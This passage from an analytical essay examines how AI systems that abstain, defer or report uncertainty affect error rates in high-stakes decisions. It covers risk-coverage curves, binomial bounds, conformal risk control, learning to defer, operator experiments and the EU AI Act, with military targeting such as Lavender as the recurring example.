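Let g(x) be 1 if the system answers case x and 0 if it abstains, and let ℓ(x) be 1 if its answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Coverage is φ = E[g(x)], where E is the average over all cases, and selective risk is R = E[ℓ(x) × g(x)] / φ. Mistakes on cases where the system abstains don't count, because nobody receives those answers.

Moving the cut-off changes both quantities, and plotting one against the other gives the risk-coverage curve. Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026), in *GLiDE*, report the figures for a current model that chooses from a list of possible answers and attaches a probability to its choice:

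| Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 18.5% |
| 0.5 | 90.8% | 13.8% |
| 0.6 | 82.9% | 10.5% |
| 0.7 | 76.1% | 8.0% |
| 0.8 | 67.9% | 5.0% |
| 0.9 | 56.0% | 2.6% |

An institution with a 5 percent cap could set the cut-off at 0.8 and use about two thirds of the answers. But it can work out from the last two rows that answers with a confidence between 0.8 and 0.9 are wrong about 16 percent of the time. The average error rate stays under the cap only because the surer answers are wrong much less often.

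The curve is useful only if the system's confidence ranks the cases roughly correctly. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, proves that raising the cut-off never lowers accuracy if, and only if, the system is no more accurate on any band of cases than on all the cases above that band taken together. This condition can fail when circumstances change. Doku tested a film recommender on ratings from a later period than its training data, using the number of past ratings as the measure of confidence. Raising the cut-off sometimes lowered accuracy, and did so as often as abstaining at random. Measures that used recent activity or disagreement between several models did better but did not remove the problem. Similarly, a system can be confident about someone because it has a long file on them, even if their circumstances changed after most of the file was compiled.

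### Searching for a cut-off

A cut-off that keeps errors below the cap in a sample may not do so in later cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure allows for this. The institution chooses a cap and a small probability δ of being wrong about it, and then:

1. It takes m cases with known answers that the developers did not use in training, and sorts them by the system's confidence.
2. It tries a cut-off in the middle and counts the errors, k, among the n cases above it.
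3. It calculates an upper bound, b, on the true error rate above that cut-off.
4. If b is below the cap, it tries a lower cut-off to include more cases. Otherwise it tries a higher one. Each round halves the range that is left, so about log₂ m rounds are enough.

The bound b is the solution of

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. The left side is the probability of finding k errors or fewer in n cases if the true error rate is b. At any error rate above b, a sample this good would be rarer still. The formula treats each accepted case like the toss of a biased coin. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) proves that this is correct for a fixed cut-off if the cases are independent draws from the same source.

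Each additional cut-off the institution tries raises the chance that a lucky sample will mislead it, so Geifman and El-Yaniv divide δ by the number of rounds. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar correction, and requires developers to finalize both the system and the list of candidate cut-offs before they look at the answers. Developers who use the mistakes in the sample to improve the system therefore need a new sample.

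Unlike a cost threshold, this procedure doesn't need calibrated probabilities. Any score will do if it ranks the cases well, including a score from 1 to 100 like the one officers described for Lavender.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on image recognition, with δ = 0.001. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, their network was right about 93.5 percent of the time. About 5,000 checked images were enough to guarantee an error rate below 1 percent at 78 percent coverage. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, capping the error rate at 2 percent reduced coverage to only 21 percent.

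*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) measured how coverage depends on the number of checked cases. Its network, which also sorted CIFAR-10 photographs, was wrong on 7.1 percent of them, and the cap was 5 percent. The best cut-off gave a coverage of 71 percent with 250 checked images, 81 percent with 500, and 85 percent with 1,000. The true error rate above the 1,000-image cut-off was about 2 percent, well below the cap, because one guarantee had to cover 315 combinations of method, cut-off and sample size, which made every bound cautious. These figures come from a single training run, so another system could need many more checks.

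None of this guarantees that the system will answer often enough to be useful. A system that answers one case in a thousand can satisfy almost any cap. According to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), researchers usually maximise coverage or report it. The paper proposes a joint guarantee of low selective risk and a minimum coverage.

### What it costs to prove a low error rate

The bound is easiest to calculate when the sample contains no errors. With k = 0 the equation becomes (1 − b)^n = δ, which gives

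b ≈ −ln(δ) / n

For 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05 and −ln(δ) is 3.0, so the bound is about 3/n. If the intelligence staff had checked 300 people on Lavender's list and found no mistakes, they could have concluded only that the error rate was probably below 1 percent. The 3/n rule also gives the earlier figure of about 3,000 error-free cases for a bound of 0.1 percent.

One error in the sample raises the requirement to about 4,700 cases, and two errors raise it to about 6,300. Searching for the cut-off also raises it. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method uses 13 rounds for a set of this size, so showing an error rate below 0.1 percent takes about 5,600 cases with no errors. With Gogulapati's 315 combinations, it takes about 8,700.

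A good system can easily fail such a test. A system that is wrong once in 2,000 cases has half the error rate that a 0.1 percent cap allows, but it has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 3,000 cases without an error. An institution that wants a reasonable chance of approving such a system has to check far more than 3,000 cases, and someone has to establish the correct answer for each one.

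### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gets its guarantee from the ranking of cases. For each case it produces a set of possible answers that is large enough to contain the correct one at a chosen rate, 1 − α. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes the most common version:

1. Choose a score that is high when an answer fits a case badly, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the answer.
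2. Calculate the score of the correct answer for each of n cases that the developers kept out of training. These cases are the calibration set.
3. Put the n scores in ascending order and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new case, include every answer whose score is q or less.

With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, q is the 90th lowest score. If the new case is of the same kind as the others, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 scores. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct answer.

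The argument works for any model, although a bad model will produce large sets. It needs one assumption, exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging population satisfy this assumption. A change in what counts as an operative, like those the officers described, would violate it. It could also fail if people learn what the system looks for and change their behaviour.

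*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee is an average over both the calibration set and the new case. The conformal method therefore needs fewer cases than the binomial bound. For α = 0.1 percent, it can start to exclude answers with 999 calibration cases, while the bound needs 3,000 clean cases. But the binomial bound gives 95 percent confidence in the cut-off that the institution uses, whereas an unlucky calibration set can leave a conformal user with an error rate above α. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) notes that no method can give the same guarantee for every individual case, given its particular features, without further assumptions about the data.

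The guarantee doesn't separately cover the cases where the set contains a single answer, even though those seem the safest to act on. Suppose a system examines 1,000 people with α = 0.1. The set contains both "member" and "not a member" for 800 of them, and only one answer for the other 200. The guarantee allows about 100 sets to miss the correct answer. A set with both answers can't miss it, so all 100 mistakes could be among the 200 people with single-answer sets.

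### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the method to other kinds of loss, provided that the loss never increases as the cut-off becomes stricter. Suppose the loss is 1 if the system recommends action against the wrong person and 0 otherwise. The institution then takes the lowest cut-off for which

(wrong recommendations in the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the worst possible result in the new case. With 1,000 calibration cases and α = 0.01, the institution can accept up to nine wrong recommendations. Under exchangeability, the expected loss on the new case is then at most 1 percent.

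However, the 1 percent cap is a share of everyone examined. If the system recommends action against only 2 percent of them, half of its recommendations could be wrong without exceeding the cap. For a killing, the institution needs to control selective risk, which is the error rate among the people it acts against.

Selective risk can rise as the cut-off becomes stricter, so it doesn't meet the condition of the original theorem. If one of 100 accepted cases is wrong and a stricter cut-off removes a correct one, the error rate rises from 1/100 to 1/99. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gives guarantees for such losses. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that with m candidate cut-offs and n calibration cases, the expected loss can exceed the cap by an amount on the order of √(log m / n). Halving the excess therefore takes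 about four times as many calibration cases. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) controls selective error, but its guarantee holds only in the limit as the calibration set grows. It recommends testing smaller sets by repeatedly splitting the data.

### Where a cap and a cost threshold disagree

Franc and colleagues proved that three apparently different goals lead to the same kind of rule. An institution can minimise total cost, as Chow did, answer as many cases as possible under a cap on selective risk, or minimise selective risk at a required coverage. For all three goals, the best policy is to rank the cases by their individual probability of error and answer those below a cut-off, and only the cut-off depends on the goal.

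With a cap, the cut-off on a single case's probability of error equals the cap plus some amount that is never negative. The institution therefore often accepts cases that are individually riskier than the cap. Four groups of cases show how far this can go:

| Group | Cases | Error rate | Errors | Error rate of all cases so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.10% |
| B | 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 | 0.20% |
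| C | 1,000 | 0.6% | 6 | 0.33% |
| D | 1,000 | 3.0% | 30 | 1.00% |

Together, the 4,000 cases meet a 1 percent cap on the average error rate, although group D has a 3 percent error rate and contains three quarters of the errors. If an institution thought a wrong action did 99 times as much harm as a correct action did good, its decision threshold would be 99 percent, and it would act only on groups A, B and C. Adding group D would make things worse by the institution's own values, because 30 wrong actions, counted 99 times each, outweigh 970 correct ones.

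Like any cut-off, the cap implies a ratio of harms. Acting on group D makes sense only if acting wrongly is at most 97/3, or about 32, times as bad as acting rightly is good. This ratio also depends on which other cases are in the pool. Suppose 6,000 more cases arrive with an error rate of 0.1 percent. The institution could then add a group of 1,000 cases with a 5 percent error rate and still keep the overall rate below 0.9 percent. It would be targeting the people in that group because it had found many easy cases elsewhere, which seems a very bad reason to kill anyone.

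The obvious fix is to apply the cap to each group separately, but this requires much more evidence. To be 95 percent confident that all four groups are below 1 percent, the institution would need about 440 cases from each without an error. Group C, whose true error rate is 0.6 percent, would have only a 7 percent chance of meeting that standard. The institution would need much larger samples to show that group C is below the cap. It would also have to know what the groups are, which it can't learn from the pooled error rate.

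### Some groups gain less than others

Abstention can also widen existing differences in accuracy between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this on five image and text datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. In one dataset, the model had to judge how two sentences were logically related. When it answered only the half of the cases it was surest of, accuracy rose from 65 to 75 percent in the worst group and from 77 to 95 percent in the next-worst. In another dataset, where the model had to recognise hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more.

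A model can be confidently wrong when it relies on a shortcut. One of the tests used chest X-rays to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss patients with fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to need treatment. If the police and civil defence workers whom Lavender reportedly marked had high scores, a stricter cut-off would have removed other people from the list before them.

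Jones and colleagues offer a partial solution. They trained models to be about equally accurate in every group before any abstention, and found that abstention then improved accuracy in all groups. This training requires developers to know which group each training case belongs to. An army would have to recognise in advance that the system would have trouble classifying police officers, and collect enough confirmed examples of them.

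Another solution is a separate cut-off for each group. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) first calibrated one cut-off for all groups of exam questions and then changed the mix of groups. The single cut-off broke the cap in up to 47 percent of trials. With separate cut-offs for subjects and levels of difficulty, the two more accurate models never broke the cap in 500 trials, which by the 3/n rule is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6 percent. But the separate cut-offs lowered coverage by 22 to 37 percentage points, and on a harder set of questions one of those models answered nothing.

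### People get the hardest cases

When a system acts only on the cases it is surest of, people have to decide the harder ones. In Gogulapati's test with 1,000 checked images, the system accepted 8,482 of 10,000 test images and was wrong on 174 of them. It would have been wrong on 534 of the other 1,518, or 35 percent. If a person decided those images and was wrong on 10 percent, the total would be about 326 errors, less than half the 708 the system would have made alone. If the person was also wrong on 35 percent, deferral would not reduce the total.

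Deferral can also undo the cap. If an analyst approves almost every deferred case after 20 seconds, the institution acts on nearly everyone, and its error rate rises back towards the average for the whole list.

Reviewers' time is also limited, and Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, calculate which cases they should review. If all errors are equally bad, the best cases to review are those closest to a probability of 50 percent. If one kind of error is worse than the other, a perfect review is worth p × B below the decision threshold, where it finds people whom the institution would have wrongly left alone, and (1 − p) × H above it, where it prevents wrongful actions. With H = 100 and B = 10, as in the earlier examples, a review is worth 5 at a probability of 50 percent, 9.1 at the threshold of 90.9 percent and 3 at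 97 percent. Its value peaks at the threshold and falls much faster above it than below. Muric and Minton assume that reviewers never make mistakes, so their results are the most that review could achieve.

### Learning to defer

Learning to defer drops the assumption of a perfect reviewer. Developers train the system on cases for which they have both the correct answer and the expert's own decision, so that it learns where the expert tends to be wrong. If the system keeps a case, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer. If it defers, the loss is a fixed cost c for the expert's time, plus 1 if the expert is wrong. The best rule is to defer when

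probability that the system is wrong > probability that the expert is wrong + c

Learning to defer can reverse the decisions of a simple confidence cut-off. Suppose c is 0.01 and the cut-off is 90 percent. If the system's confidence is 80 percent on a case that experts get right 70 percent of the time, the cut-off sends the case to the expert, but learning to defer leaves it with the system. If the system's confidence is 95 percent on a case that experts get right 99 percent of the time, the cut-off leaves the case with the system, but learning to defer sends it to the expert.

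Developers can't easily train a system on a plain count of errors, so they use a smoother function instead. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) credits Mozannar and Sontag (2020) with the first such function that provably leads to the best rule. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) treats ordinary abstention as the special case of a single expert with a constant penalty, and extends the theory to several experts. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) uses a simpler series of steps for medical and general questions, in which a small language model can pass a question to a larger one and the most uncertain questions go to a human expert.

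Learning to defer minimises the total number of errors, which is a serious weakness when the action is irreversible. In the first example above, it lets the system decide at 80 percent confidence because the expert would do worse. If the decision is whether to execute someone, neither is sure enough. The institution needs a third option, in which nobody acts, and a cap on the error rate of the actions it still takes.

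An expert's accuracy also changes over time. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists changes in expert behaviour as a limit of its analysis, and notes that responsibility can become unclear when a model and a person share a decision. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models how accuracy falls as workload grows, so the system can allow for the expert's likely fatigue. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* instead tracks the expert's record of right and wrong decisions. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests an extreme case, in which experts sorting news articles drift between perfect accuracy and random guessing. Tracking an expert's record requires finding out fairly soon which decisions were right, which is much easier for news articles than for air strikes.

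## The third position: tell a person how uncertain the case is and let that person decide

Under the third position, a person decides every case, whereas deferral sends a person only the cases on which the system abstains. For each case, the system gives the person a recommendation and some indication of how likely that recommendation is to be right.

### The case for an informed operator

The operator may know things the system doesn't. An intelligence officer might have heard that a suspect gave his phone to his brother last month, which the phone records wouldn't show. If a fact like this is fifty times as common among wrongly marked people as among correctly marked ones, it lowers the probability that the suspect was correctly marked from 99 percent to 66 percent. Learning it therefore matters more than almost any improvement in the system.

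The operator can also find out more. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, give the example of a doctor who uses an AI model to help assess photographs of skin conditions. If the model gives a moderate probability to a rare but deadly disease, the doctor can send the patient straight to a specialist. The doctor would have no reason to do this if the model showed only its most likely answer, which might be a harmless condition.

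Finally, a person can answer for the decision. Corrêa's *Better together* reviews interdisciplinary literature and identifies three claims that link human oversight to fairness, including that oversight can help reduce a system's errors and biases and that it can make particular people accountable. The accountability argument would still apply if the system were more accurate than the operator. However, an officer can only give reasons for a killing if they had enough time and information to form them. An officer who had a score and 20 seconds to decide could say little more than that the score was high.

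### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union has put much of this position into law. Its AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, which include many used in law enforcement, credit and medicine. Article 13 of the Act requires the provider of such a system to supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and how it was measured. The instructions must also give the system's performance for specific groups of people "when appropriate", and information that helps users interpret its output "where applicable".

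The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the institution using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

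A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by face recognition. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. A recital that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces allows one of the two to be the person operating the system. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, the areas where a false match could do the most harm.

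None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Act exempts systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to the Commission's *Scope and objectives*, so it would not cover a system like Lavender even if an EU country used it.

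The accuracy in the instructions is an average, and neither Article 13 nor Article 14 requires a probability for each case. A provider could comply by declaring that a system is right 90 percent of the time and warning operators not to trust it too much, but they still would not know which tenth of its outputs is wrong. It is also hard to check whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests are poorly suited to a requirement that depends on what people do with the system's output.

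### Combining the recommendation with other evidence

An operator who does receive a case probability still has to combine it with whatever else they know. Bayes' rule gives the method:

odds after both = odds given the system's output × (share of correctly flagged people with the evidence / share of wrongly flagged people with the evidence)

Suppose the system gives a 90 percent probability that a man is a militant, so the odds are 9 to 1. An informant who knows nothing about the man's phone also names him. If the informant names 60 percent of correctly flagged people and 20 percent of wrongly flagged ones, the odds triple to 27 to 1, a probability of about 96 percent. The decision threshold is 90.9 percent, as in the earlier examples, so the informant's report justifies acting.

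Suppose instead that the operator looks through the man's phone contacts and finds several known militants. The system already used those contacts, and they are the reason it flagged many people wrongly. If 63 percent of correctly flagged people and 60 percent of wrongly flagged people have such contacts, the odds rise only from 9:1 to 9.45:1. The probability is then 90.4 percent, which is below the threshold. In the whole population, 60 percent of militants and 20 percent of other people have such contacts. An operator who uses those rates will triple the odds, which counts the contacts twice, and order a strike that the evidence doesn't support.

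Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) note in *Calibrated Coarsening* that training people out of it has had limited success. It can also affect the two people who verify a biometric match. If both look at the same blurred photograph, the second confirmation may add very little to the first.

The opposite mistake is to average two probabilities that rest on separate evidence. If the operator and the system have each reached a probability, and their evidence is independent, the correct formula is

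combined odds = operator's odds × system's odds / odds from the base rate

The division is necessary because both probabilities already include the base rate. Suppose 8 percent of the people examined are militants, and the operator and the system each put the probability for one man at 44 percent. Because each independently found evidence strong enough to raise the probability from 8 to 44 percent, the correct combined probability is 88 percent, whereas averaging gives 44 percent. To know which calculation to use, the operator needs to know what data the system used, which a probability alone doesn't show.

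### Following advice and deciding well

Experiments on how to present uncertainty often measure how often people follow the system. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) explains why this isn't enough, using the example of a system that is right in seven cases out of ten. Someone who always follows it is right 70 percent of the time. Someone who overrides it in three of the ten cases is right every time if those are the system's three mistakes, but only 40 percent of the time if the system was right in all three. If the overrides are random, the expected accuracy is 58 percent.

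A new display can therefore improve accuracy just by making people follow the system's recommendations more often, even if they are no better at spotting its mistakes. That improvement would be a poor reason to adopt the display for decisions to kill, because the operator is there to catch those mistakes.

Accuracy is also a flawed measure because, as Hullman and colleagues point out, it counts all errors equally. A display that prevents ten missed militants and causes five wrongful strikes improves accuracy, but at Blackstone's ratio it does much more harm than good. Most of the experiments below report accuracy or a similar measure, so the types of error matter more than the headline results.

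### Numbers and natural frequencies

The simplest way to report uncertainty is as a number. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, tested this on 373 people who read short statements about past events, such as a car accident, and judged whether each was true. A fictitious AI also rated each statement on a slider from certain lie to certain truth. The AI was right 89 percent of the time for some participants and 54 percent of the time for the others.

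People moved away from the AI's judgement much more when it accused someone of lying. On a 100-point scale, they moved an average of 19 points towards "truth" when it had said "lie", and 5 points towards "lie" when it had said "truth". The more confident the accusation, the further they moved. Some of this is expected with any slider, because a moderate answer is further from an extreme judgement than from a mild one. But the slider can't be the whole explanation, because the shift did not grow significantly with confidence when the AI judged a statement true. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume others are honest by default, and that accusing someone has negative social consequences.

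This reluctance made the results worse. When comparing a random true statement with a random lie, the more accurate model rated the true one as more truthful 90 percent of the time, but people using that model did so only 76 percent of the time. This measure doesn't depend on where anyone draws the line between truth and lie, so extra caution about accusations can't explain the difference, and people were overriding the model in the wrong cases.

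The experimenters assigned the confidence levels at random, so a judgement reported with high confidence was no more likely to be right than one reported with low confidence, and participants had no good reason to give it more weight. An army might still welcome operators who resist confident accusations, but the experiment only shows how people react to high reported confidence. It can't show whether they would make good use of calibrated confidence levels.

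Natural frequencies present a base rate, a sensitivity and a false positive rate as counts of people. The display might show that of 10,000 people examined, 800 are militants, and that the system flags 720 of them and 920 of the other 9,200. The reader can then see that 720 of the 1,640 flagged people, or 44 percent, are militants. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Using Natural Frequencies to Improve Diagnostic Inferences*, gave 48 doctors diagnostic problems in both formats. The doctors found the correct probability 10 percent of the time with percentages and 46 percent of the time with natural frequencies.

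That improvement came from making the arithmetic easier. If the system already gives a calibrated probability for the case, the arithmetic is done, and the benefit could be much smaller. But natural frequencies also require designers to name the group they counted, as in "of 100 men with a record like this, 90 were militants", whereas "ninety percent" can leave that group out.

### Sets of possible answers

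The conformal methods described earlier produce sets of answers that contain the correct one at a chosen average rate. A doctor might see "melanoma, psoriasis or eczema" instead of "psoriasis, 60 percent". *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports that Babbar and colleagues found in experiments that such sets can make people more accurate. A set can remind a busy doctor of a possibility they would have overlooked.

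Hullman and colleagues are more doubtful about using sets to make decisions. A set doesn't show how likely each of its members is, so the doctor can't tell whether melanoma has a probability of 5 or 50 percent. This matters especially to an operator with private evidence, who needs odds to combine with that evidence. The guarantee is also easy to misread as a statement about the case at hand. Hullman and colleagues found that even published research sometimes describes it as a "personalized" measure of uncertainty.

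Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that sets are the best format for someone who wants to make the worst possible outcome as good as it can be. Such a person would order a strike only if it were right under every answer in the set, so the set would have to contain "militant" and nothing else. But when there are only two possible answers, a set containing both is equivalent to an abstention, and the mistakes can all fall in the single-answer sets, as the earlier example of 1,000 people showed.

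### Coarse categories

Showing people less detail about an AI's score can lead to better decisions. Dreyfuss and Hoong asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors to approve or reject simplified versions of real loan applications. One group had no AI, one saw the AI's exact score, and three saw only whether the score was above their group's cut-off of 30, 50 or 70 percent. People who saw the 50 percent cut-off were 4 percentage points more accurate and about 7 percent faster than those who saw the exact score. They were 6 percentage points more accurate than those without AI.

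A cut-off works by grouping cases people would get wrong with cases they would get right. Suppose a loan officer should approve everyone whose probability of repayment is above 50 percent, but distrusts the AI and approves only those above 65 percent. If the officer sees exact scores, they wrongly reject everyone between 50 and 65. If they see only "above 50", they can't tell borderline applicants from strong ones. The average probability for the whole group might be 75 percent, so the officer approves them all.

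Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that the best single cut-off is approximately the point at which someone relying only on the AI would change their decision. In their experiment, that point was 50 percent because participants earned the same bonus for every correct decision. If a wrong action does ten times as much harm as a right action does good, that point is 90.9 percent.

However, the loan specialists had no useful information beyond what the AI used, and their judgement didn't help to predict repayment once the AI's score was known. The experiment therefore tested coarse categories where the argument for having an operator is weakest. Operators who have evidence the AI lacks lose a lot when they see only a category instead of the exact probability. Suppose the category is "above 90.9 percent" and an operator's evidence divides the odds by three. If the exact probability was 92 percent, the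 evidence lowers it to 79 percent and the operator shouldn't act, but if it was 99.9 percent, the evidence lowers it only to 99.7 percent and the operator should.

The effect also varied widely between people. Men's accuracy improved almost four times as much as women's with AI assistance, although the two groups were about equally accurate without it. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that choosing a cut-off for each specialist based on their past decisions would add another 2.5 percentage points.

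### Silence on doubtful cases

An AI system can also tell an operator that a case is doubtful by abstaining, which means withholding its recommendation. Calculations of how well abstention works, including the earlier ones about deferral, usually assume that people then decide as they would have without any AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians, who made treatment decisions for written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure.

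Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and the AI gave a separate prediction for each condition. The clinicians first treated three patients without AI. Then 125 of them saw all the AI's predictions for six more patients. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few correct ones.

For the conditions the AI got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62 percent of the time on their own and 50 percent when they saw the wrong prediction. Hiding the prediction recovered part of the loss. But clinicians who knew that the AI had withheld something left sick patients untreated significantly more often than they had without AI. The effect was strongest among those who had never used AI in their work.

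Perhaps the clinicians took a withheld prediction to mean that the AI had found nothing. If so, a warning wasn't enough to prevent this, because everyone in this group had to confirm beforehand that a withheld prediction could be positive or negative. Tiredness might explain some of the effect, since the cases without AI always came first. In other respects the test favored the method. Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so the system withheld every wrong one, which no real system can do.

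An institution that fears wrongful killings more than missed targets might accept operators who do nothing when the system makes no recommendation. In a hospital, the same habit can kill a patient, and Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in respiratory failure.

### A judgement formed before seeing the machine's

With all of these formats, the operator has to judge how far to trust the system. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure that doesn't require this judgment. A person and an AI judge the case separately, and if they agree, the institution accepts their answer. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's advice, breaks the tie.

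Berger and colleagues compared this procedure with ordinary AI advice in ten datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting rearrest. The separate judgements were more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. The researchers paired decisions that people had already made alone, so no team actually worked this way. A real tie-breaker, who would know that the first two judgements had conflicted, might behave differently.

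The procedure does better because people are stubborn. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, people who saw its advice switched to its answer only 34 percent of the time, while an independent tie-breaker supported the AI 71 percent of the time. Their stubbornness helped when the AI was wrong, because they rejected its advice 80 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for the tie-breaker. The AI was right in 77 percent of cases, so the tie-breaker's gains outweighed its losses.

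This is a bad trade-off for an irreversible action if the AI's mistakes are false accusations. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 percentage points less accurate than ordinary advice. It correctly identified more of the actual positives in every dataset, but more of the actual negatives in only half of them.

An institution can keep the separate judgements and change what happens when they disagree. Suppose that 800 of 10,000 people are militants, and that the system and each reviewer have a sensitivity and a specificity of 90 percent and err independently. The last column subtracts ten for every wrongful action, as Blackstone's ratio would:

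| When the institution acts | Rightly | Wrongly | Precision | Rightly − 10 × wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system flags the person | 720 | 920 | 44% | −8,480 |
| A second person breaks ties | 778 | 258 | 75% | −1,802 |
| The system and one person agree | 648 | 92 | 88% | −272 |
| The system and two people agree | 583 | 9 | 98% | 493 |

Breaking ties gives the largest number of correct decisions to act, but only requiring all three to agree is better than doing nothing. That requirement is close to the AI Act's rule for biometric matches, but the Act doesn't require the two people to judge before they see the system's answer. The table's assumption of independence is also optimistic. In Berger and colleagues' data, tie-breakers did slightly worse than a coin toss when the AI was wrong and the first person had disagreed with it, which suggests that people and machines tend to find the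 same cases hard.

Separate judgements also take more work. Ties occurred in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset, and the stricter rule needs a second reviewer whenever the first agrees that someone is a militant. Separate judgements also depend on people being able to do the task without help. When the AI explained its advice, ordinary advice did better than separate judgements in three of 16 comparisons. All three involved fake hotel reviews, which people could barely distinguish from real ones.

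To keep the operator's first judgement independent, the institution has to record it and count it separately. Having the operator decide before seeing the system's answer isn't enough. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors decided first and then saw the AI's answer with a calibrated confidence figure. They still accepted 26 percent of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust in it was high, compared with 8 percent when their trust was lower.

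### Separate roles for the AI and the radiologist

Rajpurkar, a biomedical informatics researcher at Harvard, and Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, would separate the work itself. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* summarises their editorial in the journal *Radiology*. They argue that AI assistance has disappointed partly because radiologists don't know when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves, and they propose three ways to divide the work:

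- The AI goes first, for example by collecting the relevant history from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
- The radiologist goes first and makes the diagnosis, and the AI writes the report and suggests follow-up.
- The hospital divides the cases, so that the AI handles some alone, radiologists handle others alone, and both work on the rest.

No experiment has tested this proposal, and Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes to measure accuracy and patient outcomes. The three arrangements also differ in how well they protect the radiologist's independence. If the AI selects the history, it influences the diagnosis even if it never offers one. An analyst reading a file compiled by a targeting system is in a similar position, because the file may omit a fact in the suspect's favour. When the radiologist goes first, the diagnosis is independent, but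 the AI can't help with it.

Dividing cases between an AI and a person is a form of deferral, and its safety depends on which decisions the AI makes alone. RSNA's example is a screening system that clears normal scans and passes abnormal ones to a radiologist. The AI can miss a disease, but it can't start a treatment. An army could apply the same rule by letting a system remove names from a list of suspects but never add one. The army would miss some militants, but nobody would be killed because of the system's decision alone.

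## The fourth position: an error rate alone cannot justify an irreversible act against one person

People who hold the fourth position think that an institution may not kill someone merely because most members of some group are guilty, however large the majority. They consider a figure about the group the wrong kind of reason for acting against one of its members. If an army barred a system from adding names to a target list, they would keep the rule even after the system became more accurate, whereas someone who objected only to its accuracy could drop it. Lawyers and philosophers developed this position for courts, mostly through imaginary cases in which guilt is probable but most people still hesitate to convict.

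### The gatecrasher and the prison yard

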